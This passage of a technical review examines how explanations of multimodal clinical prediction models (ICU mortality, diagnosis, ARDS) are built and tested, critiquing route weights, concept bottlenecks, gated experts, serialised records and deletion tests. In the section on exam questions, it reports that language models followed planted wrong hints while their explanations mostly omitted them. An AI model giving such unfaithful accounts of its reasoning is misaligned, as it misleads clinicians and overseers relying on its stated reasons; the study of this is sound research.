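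*d* = Σᵣ *R*ᵣ αᵣ *e*ᵣ

Hooman and colleagues treat the product *W*ᵣ = *R*ᵣαᵣ as the route's contribution to the prediction.

They trained the model on MIMIC-IV stays with all three modalities. They used the first 48 hours of 6,677 stays to predict death in intensive care, and 11,230 complete stays to identify 25 conditions. For the second task, they left out discharge summaries, which state the diagnoses. They compared the model with four alternatives, including a network that merges three pairs of modalities into one vector and *MoE-Health* (2025), which uses a gate to send each patient's data to a few specialised expert networks.

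| Model | AUROC, death | AUROC, 25 conditions | F1, 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the modalities' vectors | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Late fusion | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Merged pairs | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Gated experts | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Ten routes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The routing model performed best on every measure, but the alternatives may have been weak. With only structured data, the routing model had an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting death, higher than three of the alternatives achieved with all three modalities. In MIMIC-III, an LSTM reached 0.862 with the same 17 measured variables. The gap could be due to differences between the patients, since this study required a chest X-ray, but it makes the comparison weaker evidence that routing does not reduce accuracy.

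#### Removing modalities from the trained model

To audit the model, Hooman and colleagues removed modalities at prediction time, without retraining. They switched off every route that contained a removed modality and rescaled the remaining coefficients to add up to 1.

| Data available | AUROC, death | AUROC, 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
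| X-rays | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Structured data and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Hooman and colleagues infer "strong synergy" between structured data and notes, but their results for predicting death do not support this. Structured data alone had a higher AUROC (0.76) than structured data with notes (0.74), though that difference is about as large as the reported variation. Adding X-rays to the structured data lowered AUROC more clearly, by 0.06.

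This result more likely comes from the model's training than from information in the notes and X-rays that makes death harder to predict. The model trained only on sums of ten routes. With one modality missing, four routes remain, and their rescaled sum may be unlike anything the final layer processed in training. The masking results therefore reflect both the loss of information and the model's poor handling of an unfamiliar input. Training a separate model for each combination of modalities would measure only the loss of information.

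The results for individual conditions vary far more than the averages. The last column below gives the F1 score from labelling every patient as having the condition. If a proportion *q* of patients have it, this score is 2*q*/(1 + *q*).

| Condition | Patients with it | All data | Without X-rays | Without notes | Labelling everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 7% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
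| Conduction disorders | 10% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Respiratory failure | 28% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Essential hypertension | 43% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The model's predictions of acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, depend almost entirely on the notes. Without them, the model does no better than labelling every patient as having the disease. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model uses particular keywords as a shortcut. Performance on respiratory failure drops without X-rays, which makes medical sense.

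For essential hypertension, the model barely outperforms labelling every patient as having the condition, even with all the data. It therefore had almost no advantage to lose when data were removed, though Hooman and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to its reliance on structured data.

#### Whether the route weights can be read

The stroke result also tests the weights. For stroke, the route "X-rays informed by notes" received 40% of the weight. Removing the X-rays switches that route off, yet F1 fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, and the weight moved to the notes-only route. Someone relying on the weights would have concluded that the chest X-ray helped to detect disease in the brain. The route probably mattered because it carried information from the notes, which the model could also get elsewhere.

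Most routes have this ambiguity. The route that combines all three modalities received the most weight overall and is the least informative about which modality the information came from. It received 15% to 17% of the weight for heart, kidney and infectious conditions, not far above the 10% each route would get in an equal split. In that equal split, six routes would include the notes, so the notes' true share could be anywhere between 10% and 60%.

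Like attention weights, these weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. Halving a route's activation and doubling its vector, with the coefficients unchanged, would leave every prediction the same but halve the route's reported contribution.

Removing the activations or the coefficients lowered the AUROC for predicting death from 0.80 to 0.71 or 0.72. This shows that the weighting improves the model's predictions, but not that a person can interpret the weights.

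If the layer after *d* is linear, a better measure would be easy to compute. With weights *u* in that layer, the logit is a constant plus the sum of *W*ᵣ(*u* · *e*ᵣ) over the routes. Each term accounts for the size of the vector *e*ᵣ and shows whether the route raised or lowered the risk, but it could not separate the modalities within a route.

Changes in the weights after masking also need careful interpretation. When the notes are missing, three of the four remaining routes contain structured data, and the four coefficients must still add up to 1. Some weight therefore has to shift towards structured data, whether or not those data give the model useful evidence.

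### Predicting through named clinical concepts

A concept bottleneck model breaks a prediction down by clinical finding rather than by data source. It first estimates named findings, such as the severity of kidney failure, and then predicts the outcome from these findings alone. A clinician can read the findings, correct one and see how the prediction changes.

Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, added clinical notes to such a model to find past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to code. Because the model labels finished stays, it can use discharge summaries, which a model that forecasts death could not.

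The model has two kinds of concept:

- A network estimates 14 concepts from 21 structured inputs. Twelve are scores for the failure of the lungs, heart and circulation, kidneys and nervous system, and two describe earlier lung disease.
- The language model Llama-3 answers eight yes-or-no questions about the notes, for example whether the patient had pneumonia or heart failure.

The final layers predict ARDS from these 22 values. The model receives the measurements only as summaries, such as the worst or average value over a period, so no concept describes whether a patient was improving or getting worse.

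On data from 1,953 patients in MIMIC-IV, adding the answers from the notes raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79. Logistic regression on the 21 structured inputs and the same eight answers reached 0.78, as did a network that combined the structured inputs with ClinicalBERT vectors of the notes. Using concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but a hospital could get nearly the same accuracy without a bottleneck, from a regression with 29 inputs. The organ scores follow fixed rules, so software can calculate them without a network when the measurements are complete.

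Narain and colleagues argue that notes are less likely to reveal the label because doctors wrote them independently of the labelling. But the clinician who assigned the labels read the patients' notes, and one of the eight questions asks whether the notes suggest ARDS. That question does not explain the whole gain, because adding only the ARDS answer gave an accuracy of 0.73, while adding only the pneumonia answer gave 0.76. Both answers still come from the kind of text used to assign the label, so the improvement may be smaller for an outcome that clinicians do not determine from the notes.

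#### Errors in the concepts

A readable concept can be wrong. Narain and colleagues compared three of the language model's answers with expert labels:

| Concept | Patients with it | Cases found | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.8% | 97% | 56% |
| Heart failure | 34.4% | 92% | 53% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.7% | 96% | 24% |

A clinician who reads "pancreatitis: yes" should expect it to be wrong three times out of four. This is probably partly because the system divides long text into chunks and records "yes" if the answer for any chunk is "yes". If each chunk has a 5% chance of a false "yes", a patient with four chunks has a 19% chance, so patients with more text have more false findings.

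The same concept can also mean different things in two systems. When Narain and colleagues extracted the eight answers with ClinicalBERT instead of Llama-3, the two systems' answers on pneumonia matched for only 33% of patients, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.68. An explanation that cites "pneumonia" should state which system produced the answer and how accurate it is.

Another problem is concept leakage, in which an estimated concept contains information about the outcome that the true concept lacks. Suppose two patients have a kidney score of 2, but the network estimates 2.3 for the one with ARDS and 2.1 for the one without. The final layers can use this difference, but a reader who is shown only a kidney score of about 2 can't see it.

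Narain and colleagues conclude that the notes reduced leakage, based partly on a rise in the mutual information between predicted and true diagnoses from 0.08 to 0.21. This measure depends only on the final predictions, so the rise mainly reflects the gain in accuracy. A more direct measure of leakage, the amount of information about ARDS that the estimated concepts contain beyond what the true concepts contain, was about the same with and without notes. With notes, the estimated concepts did contain less unwarranted information about one another.

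#### Correcting a concept

In one case, the language model wrongly reported a cardiac arrest and the system missed the patient's ARDS. Changing that one answer corrected the prediction. This is an advantage over a 768-number vector, which nobody could correct by hand.

The experiments on larger numbers of patients are less convincing. Narain and colleagues took patients whom the model had misclassified and replaced three of their concepts with the true values or with averages over the training data:

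| Model | Replacement | Missed cases corrected | False alarms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | True values | 24 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| Structured data only | Averages | 26 of 77 | 40 of 46 |
| With notes | True values | 18 of 22 | 45 of 55 |
| With notes | Averages | 17 of 22 | 10 of 55 |

In the model without notes, averages corrected as many errors as true values did, although an average contains no information about the individual patient. The experiment included only misclassified patients, so any change that reversed a prediction counted as a correction. Narain and colleagues also chose the three concepts that had produced the most corrections. In the model with notes, true values clearly helped correct false alarms. To estimate the benefit in practice, researchers would have to correct the concepts of all patients, including those the model classified correctly,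 because a clinician does not know in advance which patients the model has misclassified.

#### Finding concepts in an existing network

A hospital may want to keep its existing model. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) looked for concepts in a recurrent network that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The network used 70,770 structured features from MIMIC-III but no notes.

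For a concept such as treatment with antibiotics, Mincu and colleagues collected the network's internal vectors for patients with and without it. A linear classifier that separates the two groups defines a direction *v* in the space of these vectors. The similarity between a patient's vector and *v* indicates whether the concept is present, and the gradient of the prediction along *v* indicates whether the network uses it. Mincu and colleagues stress that a concept can be present without influencing the prediction. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the gradient along *v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a small change in the concept has no effect on the prediction, even if the vectors encode the concept clearly.

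A bottleneck model is designed to predict the outcome from the listed concepts, but researchers have to choose those concepts before training. The later approach lets them add new concepts at any time. In principle, they could apply it to the joint vector of a model that combines notes and measurements, but Mincu and colleagues did not test this.

### Gated experts

A mixture of experts combines the outputs of several small networks, and a gate sets the weight of each output for each patient. Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, gave every expert a type of information to specialise in. With measurements, notes and diagnosis codes, there are five experts: one for the unique information in each modality, one for redundancy and one for synergy. The output is

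*ŷ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*ŷ*ᵢ

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the output of expert *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. This resembles stacking with two extra terms for what the modalities share or reveal only together.

During training, Xin and colleagues replace one modality's vector at a time with random numbers. The training objective rewards the notes expert for changing its output when the notes are replaced and for keeping it the same when another modality is replaced. It rewards the redundancy expert for keeping its output the same whichever modality is replaced, and the synergy expert for changing its output each time.

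The experts' names therefore describe training goals, which the experts may not reach. Every expert receives all the modalities, so the notes expert can still use the measurements. A redundancy expert that produced the same output for every patient would meet its goal perfectly without identifying any shared information. In the MIMIC-IV experiment, these goals had a weight of only 0.01 in training, compared with 0.5 for three of the other four datasets.

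In that experiment, the models predicted whether 9,003 patients would die within one year. Adding the experts to the same type of network left AUROC at 0.688 and lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 69.8%, with about five times as many parameters. Its weights varied widely between patients, which Xin and colleagues interpret as adaptation to individual cases.

The model was less accurate when the experts agreed, so a clinician who took agreement as reassurance would have been misled. All five experts agreed on 15% of the patients, and the model was wrong for more than half of these. When the experts disagreed, it was correct about 75% of the time.

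Xin and colleagues also asked 15 people whether the weights made sense for films whose genre the model had predicted from a poster and a plot summary, and 70.4% of the ratings were positive. The ratings are evidence that the weights for films are plausible, but they do not show whether clinicians would find the weights for patients sensible or whether either set is faithful.

In *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, Park, Ding and Guo (2026) tested the same design on 129,401 hospital admissions for stroke. They had no clinical notes, so they represented the same structured records in several ways and treated each version as a modality. In two of their three setups, the synergy and redundancy experts received substantial weight. But models trained without these experts had AUROCs within 0.0001 of those of the full models.

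The result shows that a large weight on "synergy" is not evidence that the prediction requires an interaction. The full model may still have used the two experts, because the retrained models could learn to do without them. The weights also depended on how Park and colleagues had divided the record. They describe the weights as "model allocation patterns" rather than clinical evidence.

Other clinical models use a gate that selects only a few expert networks. In *MoE-Health*, which combines notes, X-rays and time series with demographic data from the first 48 hours, an expert that the gate does not select contributes exactly zero. That zero is reliable, but it measures the contribution of a network rather than a modality.

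How often an expert is selected can also reflect which data are available. *LongMoE* (2026) reports that, on MIMIC-IV, its shared experts respond mostly to notes and to combinations that include notes. Every patient in that dataset had notes, so this pattern would appear even if the notes were no more informative than the laboratory results.

The difficulty remains when attributions replace the learned gate. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) weights each expert by the size of its attributions for the current case. These weights were not automatically reliable and depended strongly on how the researchers condensed many attributions into one number.

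Researchers can test whether an expert relies only on the modality it is named after. They could keep the invented patient's notes, replace the measurements with another patient's, and compare the notes expert's output before and after the swap. If the output changes from 0.7 to 0.4, the expert also uses the measurements, so its weight cannot be reported as the contribution of the notes. Repeating the swap with many patients would show how much of each expert's output comes from the modality in its name.

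## Language models that read the whole record as text

The models described so far process notes and measurements in separate encoders. Serialisation, which means writing the whole record out as text, lets a language model read it without separate encoders. Notes, measurements and patient characteristics then enter the model as tokens in one sequence, so one attribution method can cover all three.

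### Writing a record as text

The invented patient's record might look like this:

```
Age: 71 years
Sex: female
Glasgow Coma Scale total (3 to 15): 14 at hour 0, 10 at hour 24, 6 at hour 46
Heart rate (beats per minute): 88 at hour 1, 97 at hour 25, 112 at hour 47
Lactate: not measured
Nursing note, hour 40: Patient unresponsive to voice. Family updated.
```

When the record is text, a clinician can read exactly what the model receives, which is hardly possible with a grid of 3,648 numbers. But heart rates of 99 and 100, which are almost the same input in a grid, are different tokens in text, so the model must have learned that they are close. Units are easier to handle in text, because the model can distinguish 37 °C from 98.6 °F if the unit is included. With a grid, someone has to convert the values first.

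Many serialised records leave out units and times. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, give an example in which the heart rate is "76.09, 78.75, 76.88, 69.75". The values are in time order, but the text doesn't show how many hours separate them. The pH is 7.4 four times, with no indication of whether these values were measured or filled in. For kidney transplant patients, the same researchers wrote "NA" for missing values, which keeps the gaps visible. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, list only the measurements that staff took, grouped by variable and in time order.

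The main reason to shorten the time series is the number of tokens it takes up. Seventeen variables with one value per hour for 48 hours make 816 values. At four tokens each, they use about 3,300 tokens before any notes are added, and ModernBERT, one of the models that Ravichandran and colleagues used, accepts at most 8,192. Averaging each variable over 12-hour windows leaves only 68 values but blurs recent changes.

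The layout of the record can also affect the prediction. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) wrote the same structured records in five formats. Large commercial models did best with comma-separated rows, open-weight models with nested labels and values (JSON), and small models with full sentences.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied the order of information in simulated conversations between nurses and emergency patients. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated each patient's urgency. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings, while deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor their decisions on whatever comes first. But moving the opening exchange to the end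 restored the original agreement, which suggests that its content mattered more than its position. An auditor can test a serialised record for order effects by moving the note above the measurements and running the model again. If the predicted risk changes, part of it depends on the layout, which attributions to individual words or measurements will not show.

### Accuracy compared with dedicated models

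Ravichandran and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on the standard 48-hour mortality task, which means that they continued the models' training on patients with known outcomes. They compared them with a gated fusion model that had separate encoders for notes and measurements. The table shows AUPRC on 3,236 test stays:

| Model | Notes | Time series | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
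| ModernBERT | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The two best models had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the fusion model. Some of this advantage may be due to the fusion model's older text encoder, which scored only 0.39 on notes, rather than to serialisation. A fusion model with ModernBERT as its text encoder would be a fairer comparison.

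The best language models predicted kidney graft failure with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for a tree-based model that a transplant centre is evaluating in a clinical study. With structured data alone, the language models reached 0.86 to 0.88, so their small advantage came from the notes. Ravichandran and colleagues leave explaining the predictions to future work.

Language models do worse without such training. Wang, You and colleagues gave 15 of them structured data from the first 24 hours of intensive care and asked them to predict seven outcomes. For death in hospital on MIMIC-III, the best language model had an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.909 for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees trained on 6,600 patients. For readmission within 30 days, the best language model was close to chance at 0.523, while logistic regression reached 0.733. The language models date from 2025 or earlier,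 so newer ones may do better. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) also finds that models based on simple counts are hard to beat on structured records.

### Removing whole fields

Token deletion, which explains such a model by removing one token at a time and rerunning it, fails for numbers. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, point out that deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", which is a new value rather than a missing one. In the invented patient's record, deleting the "1" from her first coma score changes 14 to 4. The record now describes an almost fully alert patient as deeply comatose, so her predicted risk probably rises, and the token "1" appears to have been lowering it. Deleting "not" from "not measured" is just as misleading.

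Some language models treat "14" as a single token. Deleting it leaves "at hour 0" without a value, which is unlike anything in the training data.

TabSHAP, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, removes a field's label and value together and leaves the instructions around the record unchanged. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the full record and add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". Rescaling the totals so that they add up to 1 gives the distribution *P*.
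2. Remove each field by itself, then remove random sets of fields. Each shortened record *S* gives a distribution *P*ₛ.
3. Measure how similar the two distributions are:

   *v*(*S*) = 1 − JSD(*P*, *P*ₛ) / ln 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 if they do not overlap.
4. Score each field by the average similarity of the records that contain it minus the average similarity of those that do not. Then shift the scores so that the lowest is 0 and rescale them to add up to 1.

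The result approximates Shapley values and takes up to 800 runs of the model per person.

Suppose the invented patient's predicted risk is 0.62. Removing her coma scores lowers it to 0.35, and removing only her blood pressure raises it to 0.85. The similarity is 0.95 in both cases, so TabSHAP can't show whether a field raised or lowered the risk. The rescaling also hides the size of the effects, because the scores add up to 1 even if no field matters much. With only two outcomes, the risk determines the whole distribution, so a researcher can still remove whole fields but report the signed change in the logit instead.

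Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP on one fine-tuned language model and two datasets, neither of which contains notes or time series. In the first, the model predicts whether each of 48,842 adults earns more than $50,000 a year from 14 facts about them. In the second, it predicts whether each of 1,025 people has heart disease from 13 facts. In both, removing fields in TabSHAP's order reduced the model's confidence faster than removing them at random or in an order taken from XGBoost.

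Applying the method to a hospital record requires deciding what counts as a field. Removing the whole line of coma scores shows how much the scores matter together. Removing only the middle score works if every score has a time, but in a bare list such as "14, 10, 6", removing the 10 moves the 6 into second place and so changes when the decline seems to have happened. Jang and colleagues' format omits lactate when nobody measured it, so removing the lactate line leaves an ordinary record. But if a model has always received a lactate line, with "NA" when there was no measurement, replacing the value with "NA" is safer than removing the line, because the model has never processed a record without one.

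### Turning notes into named features

A language model can also convert the notes into a table and leave the prediction to a simpler model. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) automates this with two language models. A strong one proposes about 90 features per round, each with a name, a description and a short list of possible values. A cheaper one assigns each text a value for each feature. A tree-based model then predicts the outcome. The strong model receives cases that the tree-based model ranked in the wrong order, so that the next features can separate them. For clinical notes, a feature might be "level of consciousness", with the values "alert", "drowsy", "unresponsive" and "not mentioned".

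Barlier and Skrlj tested the method on crowdfunding projects, book reviews and programming questions, but not on clinical data. The table shows AUROC:

| Input | Projects | Reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| + text as vectors | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| + ten named features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| + word statistics, vectors and named features | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

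The named features did better than the unreadable vectors on the first two datasets and worse on the third, which had the most technical text. Combining the two always gave the best results, and using named features alone was 0.005 to 0.038 worse.

SHAP values for the final model can show that "level of consciousness: unresponsive" raised the predicted risk, but not why the language model chose "unresponsive" or whether it was right. Extraction accuracy varies widely. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested language models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. Within one model family, accuracy was 50.4% for the smallest model and 94.8% for the largest. At 94.8%, all ten features would be correct for only 59% of patients if errors were independent. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of notes for every feature,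 as Narain and colleagues did for three of their concepts. The display should also link each value to the sentence it came from.

### Written rationales

Language models can also write out reasons for a prediction. The model in *M2G-LLM* (2026) predicts whether a patient will die within a year and generates a written rationale. For one high-risk patient, the rationale listed congestive heart failure and abnormal kidney values over several visits. The paper presents such rationales as representative samples. They are plausible, but they don't show that the model would have predicted a lower risk for this patient without the heart failure. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that even reasoning that improves a model's predictions is not automatically an explanation of them.

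#### How reasoning changes the risk score

A language model's prediction can change if it writes a rationale first. Jang and colleagues asked two language models whether 3,228 patients from MIMIC-III would die in hospital and took the probability of the answer token as the risk. When the models answered directly, their confidence in the more likely outcome ranged from 0.5 to 1. When they reasoned first, their confidence rose close to 1. For gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998, so the scores were useless for ranking patients by risk.

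One cause was that 71.7% of this model's rationales ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which all but determined the answer. The rationales also tended to mention only evidence for the outcome the model then predicted. Jang and colleagues therefore trained a model to write one rationale for death and one for survival, and then to answer without first writing a verdict. Across five datasets on death and sepsis, the new model's average AUPRC was 3.5% higher than that of the best dedicated time-series model.

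For the invented patient, such a model might list the falling coma score as a reason to expect death and a steady blood pressure as a reason to expect survival. A clinician would see evidence on both sides, but not how much either fact changed the 0.62. A language model generated the training examples by assuming each outcome and finding support for it, as instructed, so each rationale presents only the case for one outcome. Clinical experts assessed whether the rationales were medically correct and helpful, which tests their plausibility.

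#### Tests on exam questions

Most tests of faithfulness use MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 of these questions, had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions. About 10% of the reasoning steps changed the answer when removed.

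A model can use two redundant facts and still give the same answer when it loses one, so these low figures don't prove that the stated reasons were false. Redundancy may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%). They suspect shortcuts, but plenty of evidence for the right answer would produce the same pattern.

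Some of the changes may also be random. OpenBioLLM, one of the six models, gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs of the same question, and removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. Repeating the unchanged question under the same settings would show how many changes to expect by chance.

Afolabi and colleagues' hint experiment is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. They added a sentence to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without a hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so their explanations left out what had probably decided the answer.

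*Walk the Talk?* (2025) found a similar omission in models' explanations, this time of a clinical fact. It compared how much each concept affected a model's answers with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. For one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answers, but only about 10% of the explanations mentioned it.

#### Tests on patient data

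In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict acute kidney injury for 300 admissions from MIMIC-IV and name its five most important features. They compared these with the top five SHAP features of an XGBoost model.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Overlap with XGBoost's features |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 0.490 | 0.15 |
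| + XGBoost's top features | 0.520 | 0.66 |
| + four solved examples | 0.683 | 0.20 |
| + both | 0.753 | 0.74 |

XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.823. Two models can use different features, so a low overlap is no evidence that the language model listed features it didn't use. In the second row, where the prompt included XGBoost's features, the language model listed mostly the same ones, but its accuracy hardly improved. Its stated confidence was also uninformative, at 0.856 in both of the first two rows and about 0.94 in the others.

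In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that describe what would have to be different for a prediction to change, which clinicians can act on. Seven models predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol for 1,936 artificial patients who covered every combination of the chosen values. The researchers could therefore look up the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

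When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually suggested one much larger than necessary. One model, o3, chose the most extreme allowed values in 34% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested one that didn't reverse the prediction, and they found the true minimum in only 10% to 19% of cases. A clinician should rerun the model with a blood pressure of 110 before repeating its claim that this value would have made a patient low-risk.

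The most direct comparison of a model's stated reasons with its feature attributions comes from finance. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four language models whether each numerical feature, such as a company's debt, would raise, lower or not affect their prediction. The answers matched the direction of the models' SHAP values for 25% to 57% of features, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The models described each feature's effect in general, not for a particular case, so rationales for individual patients could be more or less accurate.

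None of these tests of stated reasons used records that combine notes, time series and static data. In such records, testing a rationale that cites "declining consciousness" requires removing both the coma scores and the word "unresponsive" at the same time. Removing fields that the rationale doesn't mention, such as insurance type, is just as important, because a large change in the prediction would reveal an influence that the rationale left out.

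## Testing whether an explanation is faithful, plausible and useful

Researchers can test a written rationale by removing the facts it cites and running the model again to see whether the prediction changes. The deletion test applies the same idea to attributions. Both tests measure only faithfulness, so researchers need other experiments to find out whether clinicians consider an explanation plausible and whether it improves their decisions.

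### The deletion test

The test has four steps:

1. Rank each patient's inputs by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.
2. Replace the top 5 inputs with a value that stands for missing information, such as a mask token for a word or an average for a measurement. Run the model again, then do the same with the top 10 and the top 15.
3. Replace the same numbers of randomly chosen inputs of the same kind. Repeat this several times and average the results.
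4. Compare the model's performance after ranked and random removal.

If *A* is the AUROC after removing *k* inputs, the score over *K* steps is

*D* = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*A*ᵣₐₙdₒₘ(*k*) − *A*ᵣₐₙₖₑd(*k*)]

A score of zero means using the explanation to pick out important inputs is no better than chance. AUROC stays the same if removing the inputs lowers every patient's logit by 1, so researchers should also report how much the logit changes.

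The replacement value can favour one explanation method over another. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros describes how the model's output changes as all inputs move to zero, so it has an advantage in a test that replaces inputs with zeros. A comparison between methods needs at least two replacement values.

Random removal is also a weak baseline. The latest hours of a record usually matter most for predicting death, so removing the last five hours would probably lower AUROC more than removing five random ones. Removing the hours that an explanation ranks highest should lower AUROC more than simply removing the latest hours. Removing the least important inputs first is another useful check, since Rugolon and colleagues' breast cancer explanations gave nearly the same curve whether the most or the least important inputs were removed first.

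#### Testing the fused model

The test has to use the model that made the prediction. The invented patient's notes added 0.24 to her risk by themselves but only 0.06 alongside her time series, so deleting "unresponsive" from the input to a notes-only model would exaggerate the word's importance in the fused model. X-MMP's deletion scores have this limitation.

Each modality also needs its own run. If the word scores are random but the measurement scores are good, a combined test can still look good, because removing the measurements alone lowers AUROC. A third run should remove words and measurements in a single ranked order, to test whether their scores share a common scale. This run also handles redundancy, because it eventually removes both "unresponsive" and the coma scores.

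#### Unfamiliar inputs

Replacing inputs can produce records unlike any in the training data. If every value in an hour is set to zero, for example, the patient belongs to no category of consciousness for that hour. The model's performance may then fall because it handles the unfamiliar input badly, even if the original values contained no important information.

Random removal only partly corrects for this. An LSTM may handle a blank hour worse near the end of the stay than near the beginning, and an explanation that ranks late hours highly would then score well for the wrong reason.

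Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways, each with a drawback:

- Values from other patients look realistic one by one, but they may contradict the rest of the record.
- Training with randomly masked inputs makes gaps familiar, but it produces a different model from the one a hospital may already use.
- Retraining after each removal avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new model can learn to use whatever remains. If "unresponsive" disappears from every note, the retrained model may rely on coma scores and predict just as well, even if the original model relied heavily on the word.

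### A test of both words and measurements

In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on both text and time series for the standard 48-hour mortality task in MIMIC-III. They encoded the measurements with an LSTM and the notes with ClinicalBERT, and fused them with static data by concatenation or a gate. The notes were either nursing notes or "admission notes", which they assembled from the parts of discharge summaries that describe the patient's condition on arrival. The best fused model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for either measurements or nursing notes alone.

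They used integrated gradients to rank the time points. For the words they used two methods, attention vector norms and ALTI, which estimate how much each token contributes to the language model's output vectors. They then replaced the highest-ranked tokens with a mask token and the highest-ranked time points with zeros. The table shows AUROC after each removal:

| Number removed | Top tokens | Random tokens | Difference | Top time points | Random time points | Difference |
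|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.032 | 0.664 | 0.726 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.056 | 0.595 | 0.674 | 0.079 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.065 | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.047 |

In both modalities, removing the highest-ranked inputs did more damage than removing random ones. The explanations therefore identified some of what the models used.

Ravichandran and colleagues also conclude from the larger drops that the time series are crucial to the model's performance. The test does not support this comparison well, because the text results come from a model that received only text, while the time series results come from a fused model. (They label the text model as the one for admission notes, but its AUROC of 0.80 matches that of the nursing-note model.) The units also differ in size. A time point presumably means an hour with all its 76 numbers, so five time points are a tenth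 of the grid, while five tokens are about 1% of a full 512-token input.

Removing five random time points lowered AUROC by 0.104, although the other 43 hours contain much of the same information. Much of this drop probably comes from how the model responds to hours filled with zeros. After subtracting the effect of random removal, the two modalities look much more alike, with a score *D* of 0.051 for text and 0.063 for time series. With 15 inputs removed, the difference from random removal is larger for text.

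### Retraining and randomised weights

The deletion test applies to one trained network. Retraining with a different random start produces another network, usually with similar accuracy, but the explanation for the same patient may change. To measure the change, a researcher can compare each patient's five most important variables in the two networks. With 17 variables, two random lists of five share about 1.5 variables on average (25/17), so an overlap of two is hardly better than chance.

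Some of the variation can come from the explanation method. SHAP often estimates Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same network can differ. Researchers should measure the difference between runs before retraining and use more samples if it is large. Integrated gradients has no random step, so any variation in its results comes from the networks.

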